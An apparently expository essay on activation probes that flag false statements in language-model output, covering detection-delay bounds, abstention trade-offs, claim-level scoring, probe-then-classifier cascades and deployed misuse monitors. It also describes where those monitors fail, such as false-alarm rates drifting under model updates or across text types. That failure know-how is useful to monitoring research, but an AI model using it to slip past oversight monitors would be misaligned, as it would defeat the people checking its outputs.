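The estimate of 3.5 units per token assumes that each feature follows a Gaussian distribution and is independent of the others. Both assumptions are doubtful. For example, if two features measure nearly the same thing, treating them as independent counts their evidence twice and makes the bound too low. Itkin checked the figure with a method that assumes no particular distribution and got 2.8 units, which gives a bound of 1.6 tokens. The Gaussian assumption therefore matters little to the bound, although a CUSUM detector built on it was slow, taking about 41 tokens to respond.

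More seriously, the bound treats each token as independent evidence. Some of the features summarise several tokens, so the evidence from neighbouring tokens partly overlaps. The network's scores for neighbouring true tokens had a correlation of 0.94. Itkin acknowledges that the real minimum delay is probably longer than 1.3 tokens.

Much of the estimated evidence is also hard to use. The features differ between true and false tokens mostly in their spread and only slightly in their averages. Counting only the difference in averages gives 0.40 units per token and a bound of about 11.5 tokens, so the bound depends heavily on what a detector can use. This bound matches the CUSUM detector's delay only by coincidence, because the network extracts more from the features than their averages. In practice, the network's score supplied 0.78 units per token, which would give a delay of 5.9 tokens if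 tokens were independent.

Itkin suggests using stronger evidence, possibly from hidden states, to shorten the delay. Even then, if the alarm didn't come immediately, continuation tokens would add little because they are harder to detect than onsets.

The threshold in these tests was also far too loose for stopping replies. Keeping false alarms to 1% of 120-token documents requires a rate of about 0.01% per token, or one false alarm about every 10,000 tokens (the run length). The bound grows with the logarithm of the run length, so it only doubles, to 2.6 tokens. It is unknown how many errors a real detector would still catch at that threshold.

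Even an immediate alarm can come too late to stop the next token. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library for running probes on models in live use. With vLLM, a program that serves many users' requests at once, at least one more token usually follows the one that triggered the alarm. The library can run a probe as part of generation, which lets it stop the reply. It can also run the probe alongside generation, which adds no delay but only lets the probe observe. Observing is enough for highlighting text or informing reviewers. To keep falsehoods from users, a system could hold back the latest dozen or so tokens until the probe has processed what follows them.

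### Fewer wrong answers, and fewer right ones

Obeso and colleagues tested what happens when a probe can stop a model. They used SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. Whenever a token scored above a threshold, the system discarded the answer and replied that it didn't know. For Llama-3.3-70B with a threshold of 0.5, the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, while accuracy on those questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Multiplying these rates gives the outcomes per 1,000 questions:

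| Outcome | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answer | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. Across all five models tested, it removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers and 46% to 71% of the correct ones.

Whether removing flagged answers is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Here, the probe removed 116 correct answers and 454 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. That threshold is low because the model got most of these questions wrong. If only 2% of its answers were wrong and the probe removed the same shares of correct and wrong answers, it would remove about 536 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. A wrong answer would then have to do about 32 times as much harm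 as a correct one does good. The probe might give fewer false alarms on easier questions, but it would need to give far fewer to make up the difference.

### Scoring whole claims

One response is to stop judging single tokens. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, score complete claims in four steps:

1. A second language model splits the finished text into short, self-contained claims and records which words each one came from. "He is a fellow of the academy" becomes a sentence with the person's name in it.
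2. The model that wrote the text, or a smaller one, reads each claim.
3. A probe scores the hidden state at the claim's last token.
4. The score then applies to all the words that the claim came from.

Scoring each claim at its last token avoids several problems with token scores. By then the claim is complete, so it can be true or false. A false relation between two real entities gets a score even though neither entity is wrong. If the model reads each claim on its own, an earlier error can't raise the score, because it isn't in the hidden states. On Llama-3.1-8B, the last token of a claim had an AUC of 0.80 on validation data, compared with 0.55 for the first.

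When trained on other topics and tested on biographies, the probes had AUCs ranging from 0.73 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama to 0.76 for a 405-billion-parameter one. These are lower than the entity AUCs that Obeso and colleagues report, but the tasks and texts are too different for a direct comparison. Discarding the lowest-scoring claims made the rest more accurate for most models. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, this worked better than discarding claims at random only when more than 70% of them were removed.

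When a model reads a rewritten claim, its hidden states no longer show how uncertain the author was while choosing the original words. The second model can also introduce mistakes when it splits the text. Transfer to text by other models varied. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.73 on text by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, but only 0.63 on text by the search service Perplexity.

Highlighting whole claims can suit a reader who wants to know which statements to check, although it marks many true words along with the false ones. It suits a reviewer even better, since a reviewer's question is usually about a whole claim. But a monitor that relies on it can't stop a model before the claim is finished, and Han and colleagues process the text only after the whole answer is complete.

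### Letting a slower checker decide

A probe can also be useful if it only chooses what a slower, more accurate checker examines. In the earlier text with 50 entities, the probe flags 8, so a checker that searches the web has 8 entities to look up instead of 50. If the checker does as well as the annotating model did when Obeso and colleagues tested it on planted errors, it catches 80.6% of false entities and wrongly rejects 15.8% of true ones. It then confirms 2.8 of the 3.5 correct flags and 0.7 of the 4.5 false ones, which raises the share of flags that are right from 44% to 80%.

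That calculation assumes that the probe and the checker make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true, since an obscure but real name could mislead both. The checker also never receives the 1.5 errors that the probe missed. A low probe threshold therefore makes sense here, because an extra false alarm leads to one more search rather than a lost answer.

Some misuse monitors already use a probe to select exchanges for a second model to check. Cunningham and colleagues built one at Anthropic, in which a linear probe runs on every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, but the full system flagged only 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of what the probe passed on. Kramár and colleagues found that sending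 about 8% of cases to a language model gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### Thresholds for each type of text

Because a probe's scores can shift with the kind of text, a threshold chosen on one kind may give many more false alarms on another. In Gao's experiment, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of test cases produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. False alarm rates can also differ between settings in ways that an average doesn't show. One monitor in the study, which read only text, gave false alarms in 2.7% of cases overall but in 14.3% of those involving the workplace chat program Slack. Both of its false alarms were among the 14 Slack cases, which are too few for the exact rate to mean much.

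Setting a separate threshold for each type of text requires enough examples of each. Suppose the threshold is the highest score given to any true entity across m independent answers. It is too low for a 5% limit only if none of the m answers is among the 5% whose true entities score highest, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. Keeping that risk below 5% requires at least 59 answers. The 50 entities in a single answer count as one example, because their errors may be related.

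Obeso and colleagues paid $0.70 per long answer for annotation. At that price, 59 answers cost about $41, while a limit of 0.05% of answers would take 5,990 answers and cost about $4,200. At such low rates, labelling errors become the main problem. If the annotator has marked even a few false entities as true, the probe may correctly give them the highest scores, and the threshold ends up too high.

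The check also needs repeating when the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that ordinary model updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while hardly affecting the AUC. Resetting the threshold on harmless examples restored the intended rate. For a falsehood probe, the equivalent examples are fact-checked texts.

### What deployed probes show about acceptable rates

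The misuse monitors at Anthropic and Google are the clearest evidence of the false-alarm rates that companies accept from activation probes in large-scale use. Their probes screen for dangerous requests or answers, so these rates reflect how much the companies want to avoid interrupting users and don't measure how well probes detect falsehoods.

Anthropic's figure of 0.05% covers all flagged traffic, including any real misuse, so the false alarm rate can't have exceeded it. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% increase in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for an earlier system, and they say that increase limited the system's practical use. The improvement may be smaller than this contrast suggests, because their own comparison of systems lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the previous generation. At Google, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by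 counting a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Their work informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini.

Companies sometimes accept many more false alarms when a miss could be catastrophic. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users but considered the possible harm from misuse worse. The safeguards are separate classifiers, which don't have to read Fable's hidden states.

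A wrong date in an ordinary answer is rarely catastrophic, so a system that stops replies because of factual errors would probably need a false-alarm rate closer to 0.05% per reply. If a reply has 50 true entities, that means about 0.001% per entity, a ten-thousandth of the 10% false-alarm rate at which the best falsehood probes find 70% of the errors. Much higher rates are acceptable for highlights and reviewers' questions, because a false alarm takes only a moment to check and the user still gets the answer.
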